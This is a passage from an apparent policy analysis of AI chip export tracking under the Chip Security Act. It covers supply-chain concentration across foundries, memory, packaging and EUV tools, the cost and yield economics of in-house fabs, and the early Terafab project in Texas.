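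Rehman, who has no legal background, makes two good practical criticisms of the committee's version. First, the version calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or unannounced. Second, it allows Commerce to keep a record of where exported chips are and who uses them, but does not require it to. Rehman would make the record compulsory, partly because a future treaty could use it. The June text changes neither provision.

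The Semiconductor Industry Association's complaint that the tracking mandates are untested and perhaps infeasible applies mainly to signal timing, since nobody doubts that an auditor can read a serial number. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* gives location tracking through special secure hardware, such as FlexHEG, its lowest grade, which is for technology without a working prototype. That grade doesn't cover tracking through ordinary software or firmware, which the Act would accept and Ansari considers close to ready.

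Representative Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia also suggests that the simpler version is feasible. According to Newsroom America, he said the company's representatives had reacted to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Foster, as a cosponsor, has an interest in the answer. In December 2025, however, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. A tool for willing customers doesn't provide a check on unwilling ones, but it makes it hard to argue that the simpler version is infeasible.

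### Chips that a company makes and uses at home

The committee's wording already seemed to exempt chips that a company makes and uses in the United States, whether or not it owns the fab. The June text confirms this by adding that nothing in it directs Commerce to apply the requirements to chips in the United States.

Chips that TSMC made in Taiwan and shipped to Texas would also be exempt once they arrived, though a handover between two companies in Taiwan might count as a transfer abroad. In-house production would therefore barely reduce the Act's coverage, since most of the chips left out would not have been covered anyway.

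Owning a fab may slightly widen the company's obligations for exported chips. The June text does not direct Commerce to apply the requirements to companies that only fabricate chips, such as TSMC, but this exception does not cover a fabricator that also designs them. An integrated company would be responsible for its exported chips, as Nvidia is for its own.

A company that makes chips for its own use might find compliance easier than Nvidia would. Under one of the permitted mechanisms, an American company can periodically declare that all its chips are accounted for, if Commerce is satisfied that it securely controls their operation, repair and disposal. A company that ships its own chips to its own data centre in Malaysia is well placed to meet that condition, whereas Nvidia loses control of its chips when it sells them and would have to rely on its customers. The concession is sensible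 for catching smugglers, but it also means that the same company could design, make and use the chips and certify where they are, with Commerce's power to check as the main safeguard.

The larger limitation is that a regulator cannot draw up the kind of balance the IAEA uses from export records alone. To find missing chips, it needs to know how many a fab made, how many are in use at home, and how many went abroad. The Act would provide at most the number that went abroad. If a company left chips out of its production figures and shipped them secretly, they would not appear in Commerce's record, and Commerce would have no total to show that any were missing.

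Foster says he will introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate advanced processors, with a check before each one could connect. If it applied inside the United States, it would cover chips from an in-house fab in a way the Chip Security Act does not. But it would work only if the company built its chips to require the licence to run.

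## How concentrated the supply chain is at each stage

A regulator who distrusted an in-house fab's production figures would check them against its suppliers' records. Those records are easiest to get where a few companies sell something that every AI chip needs. This is much truer of some stages than others, and market shares are only a rough guide to the differences because the shares don't all measure the same thing.

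### Three market shares for TSMC

TSMC's share of chip manufacturing is 75%, about 90% or 99%, depending on what one counts.

TSMC took 75% of pure-play foundry revenue in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint Research, a market research firm cited in Voltgrid News' *TSMC Hits 75% of Pure-Play Foundry Revenue in Q3* (2026). A pure-play foundry makes chips only for other companies, but Counterpoint Research also includes Samsung's foundry business and its work on Samsung's own chips. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5% of foundry revenue for the second quarter, Samsung 5.9% and SMIC 5.4%. Both counts cover every kind of chip that foundries make, including cheap display drivers and power controllers, but they leave out most of the chips that companies make for themselves. Intel, for example, is not in TrendForce's top ten.

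The 90% figure is Epoch AI's estimate of TSMC's share of advanced fabrication, meaning the 3- to 5-nanometre processes used for the leading AI chips. According to Jackson and Hogg, TSMC's management said in 2024 that the company's technology was used to make 99% of the world's AI accelerators. This figure is the closest of the three to what a regulator wants to know, but it is a company's claim about itself, and it leaves only 1% for all other manufacturers, including SMIC, which makes AI chips for Huawei.

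TSMC's lead has been growing. TrendForce put its share of foundry revenue at 62% in the second quarter of 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Leads Foundry Market with 62% Share in Q2*. TSMC had gained more than ten percentage points in two years, while Samsung's share had roughly halved. Counterpoint Research attributes much of the industry's recent growth to orders for AI processors, including custom chips designed by cloud companies. So far, the spread of chip design to more companies has brought TSMC more business.

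That could change. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market early in 2026, before TSMC did. But these were processors for laptops and phones, and the early start has not yet brought either company many orders for AI chips.

Most advanced wafers do not become AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world produced 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers for the 2025 production year, and that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12% of them for AI processors. That is roughly 400,000 wafers, or 33,000 a month. A single fab that started 100,000 wafers a month, made only AI processors and matched TSMC's yields could have produced three times as many processors as those four companies received. One in-house fab could therefore matter a great deal for the supply of AI processors, even if it barely changed TSMC's share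 of the wider market.

A regulator can't learn how many AI chips exist by counting advanced wafers, because a foundry that makes phone chips could switch some of that capacity to AI chips without adding any.

### What the other figures count

Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives shares of memory revenue. I-Connect007's *Advanced Packaging Key to AI Chip Performance as Moore’s Law Slows* cites a packaging estimate by the research firm DIGITIMES that groups packagers by nationality.

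| Stage | Recent figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, over 80% (Jackson and Hogg, 2025) | GPUs used for AI | Google's and Amazon's chips, which are not GPUs |
| Leading-edge logic | TSMC, about 90% (Epoch AI, 2025) | Fabrication at 3 to 5 nanometres, for all uses | AI chips made on older processes, as in China |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% (Counterpoint Research, second quarter of 2026) | Revenue | How many stacks each company sold |
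| Advanced packaging | Taiwanese companies, about 77% (I-Connect007, 2024) | Packaging of data-centre AI chips, including server CPUs | Which companies, and where their plants are |
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% (Jackson and Hogg, 2025) | Companies able to sell them | Machines already in fabs, and older lithography |

### Company-designed chips

Nvidia's share looks smaller when the count includes every kind of AI chip. According to Epoch AI, Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of the Tensor Processing Units it designs for itself. Such comparisons use H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100, so one of Google's seventh-generation chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. Because this is a theoretical speed, it doesn't reflect how well a large group of chips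 works together.

It is harder to tell how much ground company-designed chips have gained since 2022. Epoch AI's records begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for everyone else, so a chart of the whole period would show the later additions rising from zero only because their earlier output wasn't recorded. Their output has certainly grown, but so has Nvidia's. Nvidia gained ground by one measure, its share of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) shows rising from roughly 45% in early 2024 to over 75% in late 2025. Part of that rise came from US export controls, which shut out Chinese buyers, and part from Nvidia's decision to put more memory in each chip. Still, the common view that Nvidia is steadily losing the market to its own customers is not clearly right, at least up to the end of 2025.

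Google also splits the design of its chips with Broadcom, another chip company. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that Google designs the general architecture, while Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Google does not disclose how many chips it receives, so Epoch AI calculates the number from what Broadcom tells investors about its AI revenue and an estimate of what each chip costs.

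Estimates of this kind are imprecise even for Nvidia, which discloses more than any other designer. Epoch AI estimates from a model that Nvidia had shipped 2.54 million Blackwell chips (the generation after the H100) by October 2025, but a total given by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, works out to 3 million. The difference of 460,000 is several times the 100,000 processors that Barnett gives as the upper end of the range for training a frontier model. A government could demand exact figures instead of relying on such estimates. But if Google did Broadcom's and TSMC's work itself, outsiders would lose the accounts they now use to estimate its production.

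### Memory and packaging

High-bandwidth memory is a much better sign of AI chip production than advanced wafers, because little of it goes into anything else. The same four designers that took about 12% of advanced wafers took over 90% of high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025. It is also the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that its share of spending on components rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while the share spent on processor dies stayed near 13 or 14%.

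The ranking of the three HBM suppliers has been changing. SK Hynix's share of HBM revenue fell from 64% in the second quarter of 2025 to 50% a year later, while Samsung's rose from 15% to 33%. The investment bank Bernstein thinks Samsung moved ahead in the third quarter of 2026, with $8.7 billion to SK Hynix's $7.6 billion, according to Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. The order matters very little for governance, because a regulator would need records from the same three companies either way.

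Bernstein got its figures from South Korean export statistics, and could separate the two companies because they ship from different provinces. The same statistics showed that 22% of September's exports went to Malaysia. If a bank can learn that much from published totals, a government with the individual customs declarations should be able to see when a new fab in Texas starts buying memory.

Advanced packaging is also concentrated, but it is changing faster. TSMC's CoWoS lines could process roughly 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, according to the industry estimates that Epoch AI uses. Epoch AI first calculated that the four designers had over 90% of CoWoS capacity in 2025, and later put their share at 80 to 85% once TSMC had expanded. Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) describes Intel's attempt to win customers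 with its own packaging method, EMIB, which avoids the large silicon slab that makes CoWoS expensive. The change is slow, since DIGITIMES expects Taiwanese companies' share of AI packaging to fall only to about 70% by 2030, but packaging still seems the most likely of the stages after the wafer fab to spread to more companies.

### The machines

ASML's monopoly on EUV lithography is the most complete in the supply chain. Nikon and Canon, the other big makers of lithography machines, never got EUV to work commercially. ASML itself depends on few suppliers. It bought a maker of light sources and owns 24.9% of the Carl Zeiss subsidiary that manufactures its optics. It has also invested in Mistral, a French AI developer, so it has some stake at both ends of the supply chain.

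A fab needs hundreds of other machines. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, are best known for machines that deposit and etch thin films. KLA, also American, specialises in inspecting and measuring wafers. Tokyo Electron, in Japan, makes equipment that includes machines for coating wafers before lithography and developing them afterwards. The number of suppliers a fab can choose from for each step is a better guide to a company's importance than its share of total equipment sales, because an etching machine cannot do an inspection machine's job. Some steps have two or three suppliers, and a fab that loses one may have to requalify its whole process with another's machine.

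### Putting a number on concentration

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten companies scores 1,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Squaring gives the largest companies nearly all the weight, so the number of small companies has little effect on the index.

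Based on TrendForce's revenue figures, the foundry industry has a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 5,350, of which TSMC alone accounts for 5,256. The index is about 3,900 for high-bandwidth memory and 10,000, the maximum, for EUV machines.

Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of advanced logic at 90%, which places the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (the sum of squared percentage market shares) between 8,100 and 8,200. TSMC contributes 8,100, and the remaining 10% adds 100 if one company holds all of it and less if several share it. The table shows how the index would change if new in-house fabs took all their share from TSMC.

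| Case | TSMC's share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 90% | 8,100 to 8,200 |
| One new in-house fab with 10% | 80% | 6,500 to 6,600 |
| Five new in-house fabs with 8% each | 50% | 2,820 to 2,920 |

Even with five new manufacturers, the concentration index for advanced logic chips would be far above the level that American antitrust officials consider highly concentrated. Someone who relied on the index might conclude that in-house fabs would hardly affect governance.

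The usual industry statistics might not include in-house fabs. TrendForce counts foundries' revenue, and an in-house fab that sells nothing has none. Suppose a company moved orders worth 10% of all foundry revenue from TSMC to its own fab. The figures would omit that fab, so TSMC would have 62.5 of the remaining 90 percentage points, or about 69%, and the concentration index would fall from 5,350 to about 4,940.

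### Why the index is a poor guide for governance

The index was designed to show whether companies have the power to raise prices. A regulator of AI chips cares more about how many chips are beyond its reach, and either can change without the other. In high-bandwidth memory, for example, the index fell from about 4,760 to 3,910 in the year to mid-2026. That is a real improvement by the standards of competition policy, but no new company entered the market and no memory stack became harder to trace.

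A manufacturer can also matter to governance while barely changing the concentration index. Counterpoint Research expects companies to ship over 130 million AI processors with advanced packaging in the next five years, or about 26 million a year. A manufacturer with 0.5% of that would make 130,000 chips a year, enough for a frontier training run, but would add only a quarter of a point to the index.

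If a fixed share of AI chips leaks, the leak becomes more worrying as the market grows. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products rose from $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $102.3 billion two years later. A leak that was too small to matter in 2022 could now, at the same percentage of the market, be large enough for a serious training run.

The index also does not account for jurisdiction. A new manufacturer with 8% of advanced logic adds 64 points whether its fab is in Texas or Shanghai. CXMT, a Chinese company, raised its share of the ordinary memory chip market from 4% to 10% in the year to mid-2026, which added only 84 points to the index. High-bandwidth memory is built from chips of this type, so a government that relied on the three existing suppliers would want to know about CXMT's growth long before it was visible in the index.

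For now, most computing power is within reach of American law or of governments that cooperate with the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Ownership elsewhere has become more concentrated. Epoch AI put the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. A US regulator trying to locate most chips could start with those five companies, even if any of them had its own fabs.

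### Whether the chokepoint moves to the suppliers

An AI company that built its own fab instead of ordering wafers from TSMC would have to buy machines from the companies that equip TSMC. On this view, the chokepoint moves from the foundry to the toolmakers, of which there are still very few. But this changes what a government can do with the chokepoint, mostly for the worse.

A leading-edge fab takes years to build and equip, and its machines are ordered early, so toolmakers would have useful warning of a new fab well before it produced anything. The long lead time also means that refusing to sell machines limits future capacity but does not affect fabs that already have them. When a foundry refuses an order, by contrast, the customer goes without chips within months.

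The record of an EUV machine's sale shows little about what a fab produces once the machine is installed. If, for illustration, each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures and one machine can do 80,000 exposures a month, a fab with 25 machines could process 100,000 wafers a month. If its engineers reduced the number of exposures to 18, the same machines could process about 111,000. An estimate that still assumed 20 exposures would miss the extra 11,000 wafers, more than twice the 5% undercount that a small lie about yield would hide in a fab of this size. The sale record also doesn't show whether the machines are printing AI processors or phone chips, which use the same processes.

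Toolmakers keep some influence after the sale because advanced machines need regular maintenance, spare parts and software from the companies that built them. Without these, a fab would gradually lose output and yield. A government could threaten to cut off this support, as the United States has done with some Chinese fabs. The effect would probably take months, and an owner who expected a cutoff could hoard parts or strip some machines to keep others running. Service engineers also see which machines are in use, but their employers have promised customers confidentiality, so a regulator would need a law requiring them to report.

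This sort of leverage would matter most against a fab that had stopped obeying the rules, for instance in a country that had left a treaty. The US government doesn't need it for a fab in Texas, which it can inspect or shut down by law. To use it elsewhere, the US would need help from other governments, since the Dutch government regulates ASML and the Japanese government regulates Tokyo Electron.

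Memory is the better chokepoint for most purposes. In Epoch AI's model, designers acquire it at least eight weeks before a chip ships, so a halt in deliveries would take effect much sooner than a ban on machines. The main weakness is that buyers can stockpile memory. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before US controls closed that market. That would be enough for 875,000 AI chips at eight stacks per chip.

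The memory makers are also less independent of their customers than they once were. All three have sold out of high-bandwidth memory, and major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the EUV machines for them. SK Hynix would still be a separate company with its own accounts, but it would probably be less willing to report on a customer that had paid for its factory, and that customer would presumably expect priority access to the output. A company that made its own memory would not need such a supplier, but it would still have to buy EUV machines, which memory makers also use.

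## What it costs to build and run a leading-edge fab

How much in-house fabs could weaken governance depends partly on how many there are. A company would have to spend roughly $25 billion to build one, wait three to five years for full production, and then keep the plant busy. Most companies that used to make their own advanced chips have stopped doing so.

### Why chip companies stopped owning fabs

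In the industry's early decades, companies such as Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments designed chips and made them in their own plants. They could afford to because a fab cost a few million dollars in the late 1960s. The cost had reached the low billions by the early 2000s, and a leading-edge fab in the United States now costs $10 billion to $20 billion or more, according to *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics. This exponential rise is known as Rock's law. If a fab cost $4 million in 1968 and $20 billion in 2025, the cost doubled about every 4.6 years.

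A fab costs nearly as much when it is idle as when it is full, so its owner needs enough orders to keep it busy. By the 1980s, few companies could count on filling a fab with their own products, and the market was splitting into thousands of specialised chips that sold in different volumes. Separating design from manufacture was also becoming easier, because design software was becoming standardised and process design kits let outsiders design chips for a fab without knowing its trade secrets. Designers could now pay a foundry by the wafer, and the foundry could fill its machines by combining their orders.

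TSMC still benefits from pooling demand from different customers. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose 20% from the previous quarter, while its smartphone revenue fell 4%. A company that made only phone chips would have had spare machines that quarter, but TSMC had other customers waiting to use them.

Foundries spread the cost of research too. TSMC spent $6.4 billion on it in 2024. If the owner of a single fab that started 50,000 wafers a month spent that much a year, research would add about $10,700 to the cost of each wafer.

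ICLE argues against antitrust action in this industry, so it has a reason to present concentration as efficient. But the cost pressures it describes would also apply to an AI company, whether or not ICLE is right about antitrust.

### What a fab costs now

TSMC originally planned to spend $65 billion on its first three fabs in Arizona, or about $22 billion each. In July 2026 it added $100 billion, bringing its planned investment there to $265 billion. C.C. Wei, its chairman and chief executive, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the new money would probably pay for four or more plants, including packaging. That is up to $25 billion per plant. One of ASML's newest EUV machines costs more than $400 million.

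Staying at the leading edge means paying for new capacity every few years. TSMC began volume production at 3 nanometres in late 2022 and at 2 nanometres in late 2025, and it has scheduled the next full generation for 2028. An AI company that built one fab and stopped would be a generation behind in about three years.

TSMC plans capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, roughly double the $29 billion it spent in 2024. It spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months of that year (张, *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*). It is building or equipping about 20 fabs at once, compared with its usual four or five. Intel's capital spending fell from $23.9 billion in 2024 to $14.6 billion in 2025.

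Asked about Terafab on TSMC's April earnings call, Wei said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Wei has an obvious interest in discouraging customers from becoming competitors, but TSMC's own schedule is consistent with his estimate. TSMC had finished constructing its second Arizona fab by April 2026 and did not expect volume production there until the second half of 2027, so even the most experienced manufacturer expected to need at least 14 months after the building was complete. A new 3-nanometre fab in Taiwan should start volume production in the first half of 2027, and one in Japan in 2028.

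TSMC has worked faster. In the early 2010s, it spent $9 billion and assigned 6,000 full-time employees to bring up a fab for Apple's phone processors in eleven months, according to Apple's Jeff Williams. But TSMC already had those employees, while a new entrant would have to hire its own, mostly from TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

It would also have to order machines while TSMC was equipping those 20 fabs. TSMC plans its purchases with toolmakers well in advance and says it expects no bottleneck, but a first-time buyer has no such arrangement. An analyst on the July call said ASML had just announced that it would expand its EUV capacity for 2028. That would help, though TSMC's established competitors will want those machines too.

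### Whether it would be cheaper than buying from TSMC

If an AI company built a $25 billion fab and wrote off the cost over five years, its capital cost would be $5 billion a year. A fab that can start 50,000 wafers a month can start 600,000 a year, so the capital cost would be about $8,300 per wafer at full capacity. If the company used only half the capacity, the capital cost would be about $16,700 per wafer. It would also be about $16,700 at a fab that cost the same but had half the capacity, even if that fab were full.

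The other costs are harder to pin down, because foundries do not publish their prices or their costs per wafer. The figures here are round assumptions:

- Wages, chemicals, power and maintenance cost $5,000 per wafer.
- The company spends $2 billion a year on developing or licensing its process, far less than TSMC spends on research.
- A foundry would charge $20,000 per wafer.
- Each wafer holds 64 large processor dies, as in the earlier counting example, and the foundry's yield is 60%.

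| Source of wafers | Cost per wafer | Yield | Cost per working die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | $20,000 | 60% | $520 |
| In-house fab, full | $16,700 | 60% | $430 |
| In-house fab, full | $16,700 | 30% | $870 |
| In-house fab, half full | $28,300 | 60% | $740 |
| In-house fab, half full | $28,300 | 30% | $1,480 |

The in-house fab is cheaper only if its utilization and yield are both high enough. If it matches the foundry's yield, it has to run at 78% of capacity or more to break even. If it runs at full capacity, it needs a yield of at least 50%. These thresholds also depend on the foundry's price. At $30,000 per wafer, they fall to 47% of capacity and a 33% yield. At $15,000, the fab would lose money even if it ran at full capacity and matched the foundry's yield.

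The calculation understates the fab's costs by leaving out the return that investors expect. A 10% return on the money still tied up in the plant would add about $2,100 per wafer, more than half of the saving in the best case. The calculation also overstates costs by assuming that the machines last only five years, when they can keep working after that. TSMC's chief financial officer told analysts that margins on older processes are generally very high once the company has written off the equipment. An AI company could benefit from this too if it still had a use for older chips, while a foundry can sell that capacity to someone else.

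The in-house fab in this example saves money only because TSMC charges much more than it spends. TSMC's gross margin in the second quarter of 2026 was 67.7%, so production took up less than a third of revenue. On a $20,000 wafer, that would be about $6,500, less than the in-house fab's capital cost alone. The average includes older plants that TSMC has already paid for, so a wafer from a new plant probably costs it more, but the in-house fab's costs are still well above TSMC's. If TSMC lowered its price to $13,300, it would still have a gross margin of about 51%, and the in-house fab would be the more expensive option.

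But the price of a die matters less to an AI company than this suggests. Epoch AI estimated that processor dies were only 13 or 14% of what designers spent on components. The best case in the table would therefore cut the component bill by about 2%, which is a poor reason to risk $25 billion. Even the worst case would raise the bill by about 25%, which a company desperate for chips might accept.

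### Why yield takes years to improve

A single fault in the wrong place can ruin a die, so large dies fail more often than small ones. In the simplest model, the chance that a die works is *e*^(−*AD*), where *A* is its area in square centimetres and *D* is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. If a new process has 0.2 such defects per square centimetre, 82% of phone processors measuring one square centimetre would work, compared with 20% of AI processors measuring eight.

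To reach a 60% yield on the larger die, engineers would have to reduce defects to about 0.064 per square centimetre. They can tolerate more defects if they switch off the faulty parts of a die, but big AI processors are still a difficult first product. A foundry can begin with phone chips and earn money from them while the process improves, but a fab that makes only AI chips can't.

Engineers find the causes of defects by looking for patterns. If dies fail repeatedly in the same part of the wafer, they try to trace the fault to a particular machine or step, change something, and check whether later wafers are better. Higher volume helps because rare faults show up more often. A problem that affects one wafer in 1,000 will appear about 50 times a month in a fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month, but only about once a month on a pilot line that starts 1,000. A rich owner can run more experiments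 at once, but it can't do much to shorten the months a wafer spends going through hundreds of steps, and some experiments only make sense after earlier ones have finished.

TSMC tries to shorten this work by putting each new process in Taiwan first, close to the engineers who developed it. Even so, new processes are much less profitable at first. TSMC's gross margin slipped to 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026 as it shipped more 2-nanometre chips, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) and 张. TSMC had predicted that the new process would take 3 to 4 percentage points off its margin, partly offset by other improvements. The process brought in only 8% of wafer revenue that quarter. To lower the overall margin by 3 to 4 points, its own gross margin would have to be roughly 20 to 32%, compared with about 70% for the rest of the business. This estimate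 is rough, partly because some of the cost may come from production lines that had not yet shipped anything.

TSMC's 3-nanometre process entered production in late 2022, and the company expected it to reach the company-average margin only in the second half of 2026. That is nearly four years for the market leader, and a newcomer would probably need longer.

### What happened to companies that tried

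Intel is the best available test of an in-house fab at the leading edge. It has decades of experience and a large business of its own to supply, yet its foundry division lost about $30 billion in the eleven quarters from the start of 2024 through the third quarter of 2026, more than the price of the fab in the example. *Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit* (Lapedus) puts the losses through mid-2026 at $28 billion, and *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) reports another $1.9 billion for the third quarter.

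Almost all of the division's sales are to Intel itself. The division's revenue was $6.7 billion in the third quarter, and Intel subtracted $6.3 billion of sales between its own divisions when calculating its total revenue (Blackwood, 2026, *Intel's Q3'26 financial results*).

These losses depend on what Intel's product divisions pay the foundry for wafers. If they paid more, the foundry would lose less and the product divisions would earn less, but Intel's total profit would be the same. Intel as a whole had an operating margin of 15.3% that quarter. An AI company's fab could similarly show an accounting loss and still be worth having if its chips supported a profitable business. Intel's foundry loss also fell from $2.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $2.1 billion in the second, and Intel has cut the cost of its newest production process, 18A, by 40%.

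Intel warned in its 2025 results that it might pause or abandon its next process, 14A, and later leading-edge processes if it could not win a significant outside customer. Its revenue that year was $52.9 billion. If a company of that size doubts that its own products can support the next generation of manufacturing, most AI companies should doubt that theirs can. Intel has continued developing 14A and issued a nearly final design kit in October 2026, but Blackwood noted that the third-quarter results did not name a new outside customer that would use the process in high volume.

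Intel had led chip manufacturing for decades but lost that lead by 2020 through a technical decision. It used older lithography for its 10-nanometre process instead of adopting EUV, which was then unproven. ICLE considers that choice reasonable given what Intel knew at the time, but the process ran into serious trouble. A new entrant would have to make many such decisions with less experience.

Samsung has struggled too, with low yields when it introduced its 3-nanometre process. It was also close to delaying its new plant in Taylor, Texas, for lack of customers until Tesla placed a large order. Tesla got access to a leading-edge American fab by promising to buy from it, and Samsung paid for the plant.

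GlobalFoundries stopped trying to compete at the leading edge in 2018. Four years earlier, it had licensed a 14-nanometre process from Samsung because its own had fallen behind, and it used that process to make chips for AMD. It then needed a process for the next generation and worked on its own at 7 nanometres, but abandoned it after deciding that the likely returns did not justify the risk.

The worst results come from newcomers. In China, about a dozen fab projects backed by provincial governments and investors failed after spending an estimated $50 billion to $100 billion in total, and none produced revenue. Their backers had money but too little technical knowledge, and they could not assemble a working supply chain. These failures show how much money a bad fab project can use up, but they aren't a fair sample of what a well-run AI company could do.

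Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, is a better comparison. It had government support and started from its partner IBM's research on 2-nanometre transistors, but its original plan was still to begin volume production in 2027, five years after its founding.

### Why an AI company might build one anyway

AI companies today are much richer than the chip companies that gave up, and the $25 billion fab in the example is no longer impossibly expensive for the largest of them. Nvidia's customers paid $102.2 billion for its AI computing products in the year to January 2025, about four times the fab's price. Jackson and Hogg note that spending on AI infrastructure contributed an estimated 1.1 to 1.2% to US economic growth in the first half of 2025, more than internet infrastructure did around 2000.

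Filling the fab is harder than paying for it. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used about 33,000 advanced wafers a month for AI processors in 2025. That demand would have left a third of the example fab idle, and the fab would have lost money at a foundry price of $20,000 per wafer.

But demand is growing fast. In January 2026, TSMC forecast that its revenue from AI chips would grow by a mid-to-high 50s percentage a year over five years, and in July Wei said the outlook had become stronger. If the number of wafers grew by 50% a year, those four designers would need about 250,000 a month by 2030, and a company would need about 16% of that total to keep the fab 78% full. If wafers grew by 25% a year, it would need nearly 40% of the smaller total. The 50% rate is optimistic, because revenue tends to grow faster than wafer numbers when prices are rising.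 A company could make up some of a shortfall with its own server processors, which use the same manufacturing processes. Wei expects AI agents to need more of these processors.

The chip shortage is probably the best argument for building a fab. Wei described the gap between supply and demand as very large and expected demand to stay strong until 2029 or 2030. A customer that cannot get enough wafers may lose far more from delayed products than from running an inefficient fab. It might also worry about rising prices. Wei said TSMC would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers could not survive that, but he joked about being jealous of the profits memory makers have earned from their own shortage.

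A new fab would take years to relieve a shortage, however. If a company broke ground in early 2027, the fab would reach full production between 2030 and 2032 by Wei's estimates, after most of TSMC's 20 current projects should have started operating. The shortage might be over by then. It may also be smaller than it looks, because customers who fear missing out tend to ask for more than they need. Wei said that he believed what each customer told him about its needs, but not all of their accounts taken together.

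Licensing an existing process would save some time. TSMC says it takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build capacity for it and reach high volume. A company that licensed a process could skip much of the development, but would still have to learn to run the process in its own plant. It would also need a company willing to license its process, and those with the best processes want to sell wafers instead.

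Government subsidies can lower the cost, but a subsidy the size of Intel's would not change the result much. Intel collected $1.6 billion in government incentives for capital projects in 2025, about 11% of what it spent on them. In the example, an 11% subsidy would save about $900 per wafer and lower the yield at which a full fab breaks even from 50% to 47%. A state that wanted domestic chips at any price could pay far more and ignore the losses, as China's support for SMIC suggests.

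A company can also secure its chip supply without owning a fab. Apple persuaded TSMC to borrow $7 billion and build capacity for Apple's chips, and in return relied on TSMC for its most important ones. Other large customers could offer to pay in advance or commit to buying a plant's output for several years. This would give them most of the security of owning a fab and leave the technical risk with the manufacturer. This matters for governance because a fab that serves one customer under contract still belongs to an outside company with its own records.

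### How many in-house fabs are plausible by the early 2030s

AI companies will most likely own zero or one new leading-edge fabs in volume production at the end of 2032. Two is plausible, and more than three would be very surprising. This estimate is a judgement based on the evidence above, not a formal model. It excludes Intel's and Samsung's fabs, which are already operating, and any fabs in China, where the state may care little about profit.

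The timetable rules out many candidates. A company that licensed a process would have to start construction between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029, depending on how quickly it could build and learn. A company that developed its own process would have to start by the end of 2027 at the latest. Only a few companies will have enough demand to fill a large fab, and those are the customers that TSMC, Samsung and Intel will work hardest to keep.

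A few things could raise the number. If foundry prices rose well above the level in the example, even a mediocre fab would pay for itself. An established manufacturer might license its process and send experienced engineers, which would remove the greatest technical obstacle. War or a blockade around Taiwan would make almost any domestic fab look worthwhile, though it would also disrupt the supply of machines and parts. A fall in AI spending would probably reduce the number to zero, because a company short of money would cancel a half-built fab before its chip orders.

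One fab like the example, running at full capacity with a 60% yield, could make about 11.5 million two-die AI chips a year. Counterpoint Research forecasts an average of about 26 million a year for the whole industry.

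## Terafab and other plans by AI companies to own fabs

Terafab, in Texas, is the main attempt by a Western AI company to build a leading-edge fab. Elon Musk announced it in March 2026 as a joint project of Tesla and SpaceX, both of which he runs. SpaceX had become an AI developer in February, when it took over xAI, the maker of the Grok models. The companies plan to make, package and test both processors and memory on one site. A regulator would then be unable to compare the fab's production figures with a memory supplier's invoices or a packager's counts, which are the two best outside checks on those figures.

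As of early December 2026, Terafab had not produced a chip. It had a site, tax agreements, a licence for Intel's manufacturing process and, reportedly, some machines on order.

### From Austin to Grimes County

Teslarati's *Elon Musk launches TERAFAB* described the March plan as a $20–25 billion joint venture that aimed to produce one terawatt of AI computing hardware a year. Two fabs would each make a single design, according to AutoTechInsight's *Tesla and SpaceX to build advanced chip facility Terafab in Austin*. One design was for Tesla's cars and humanoid robots, and the other was for SpaceX's data centres in space. Intel joined on 7 April.

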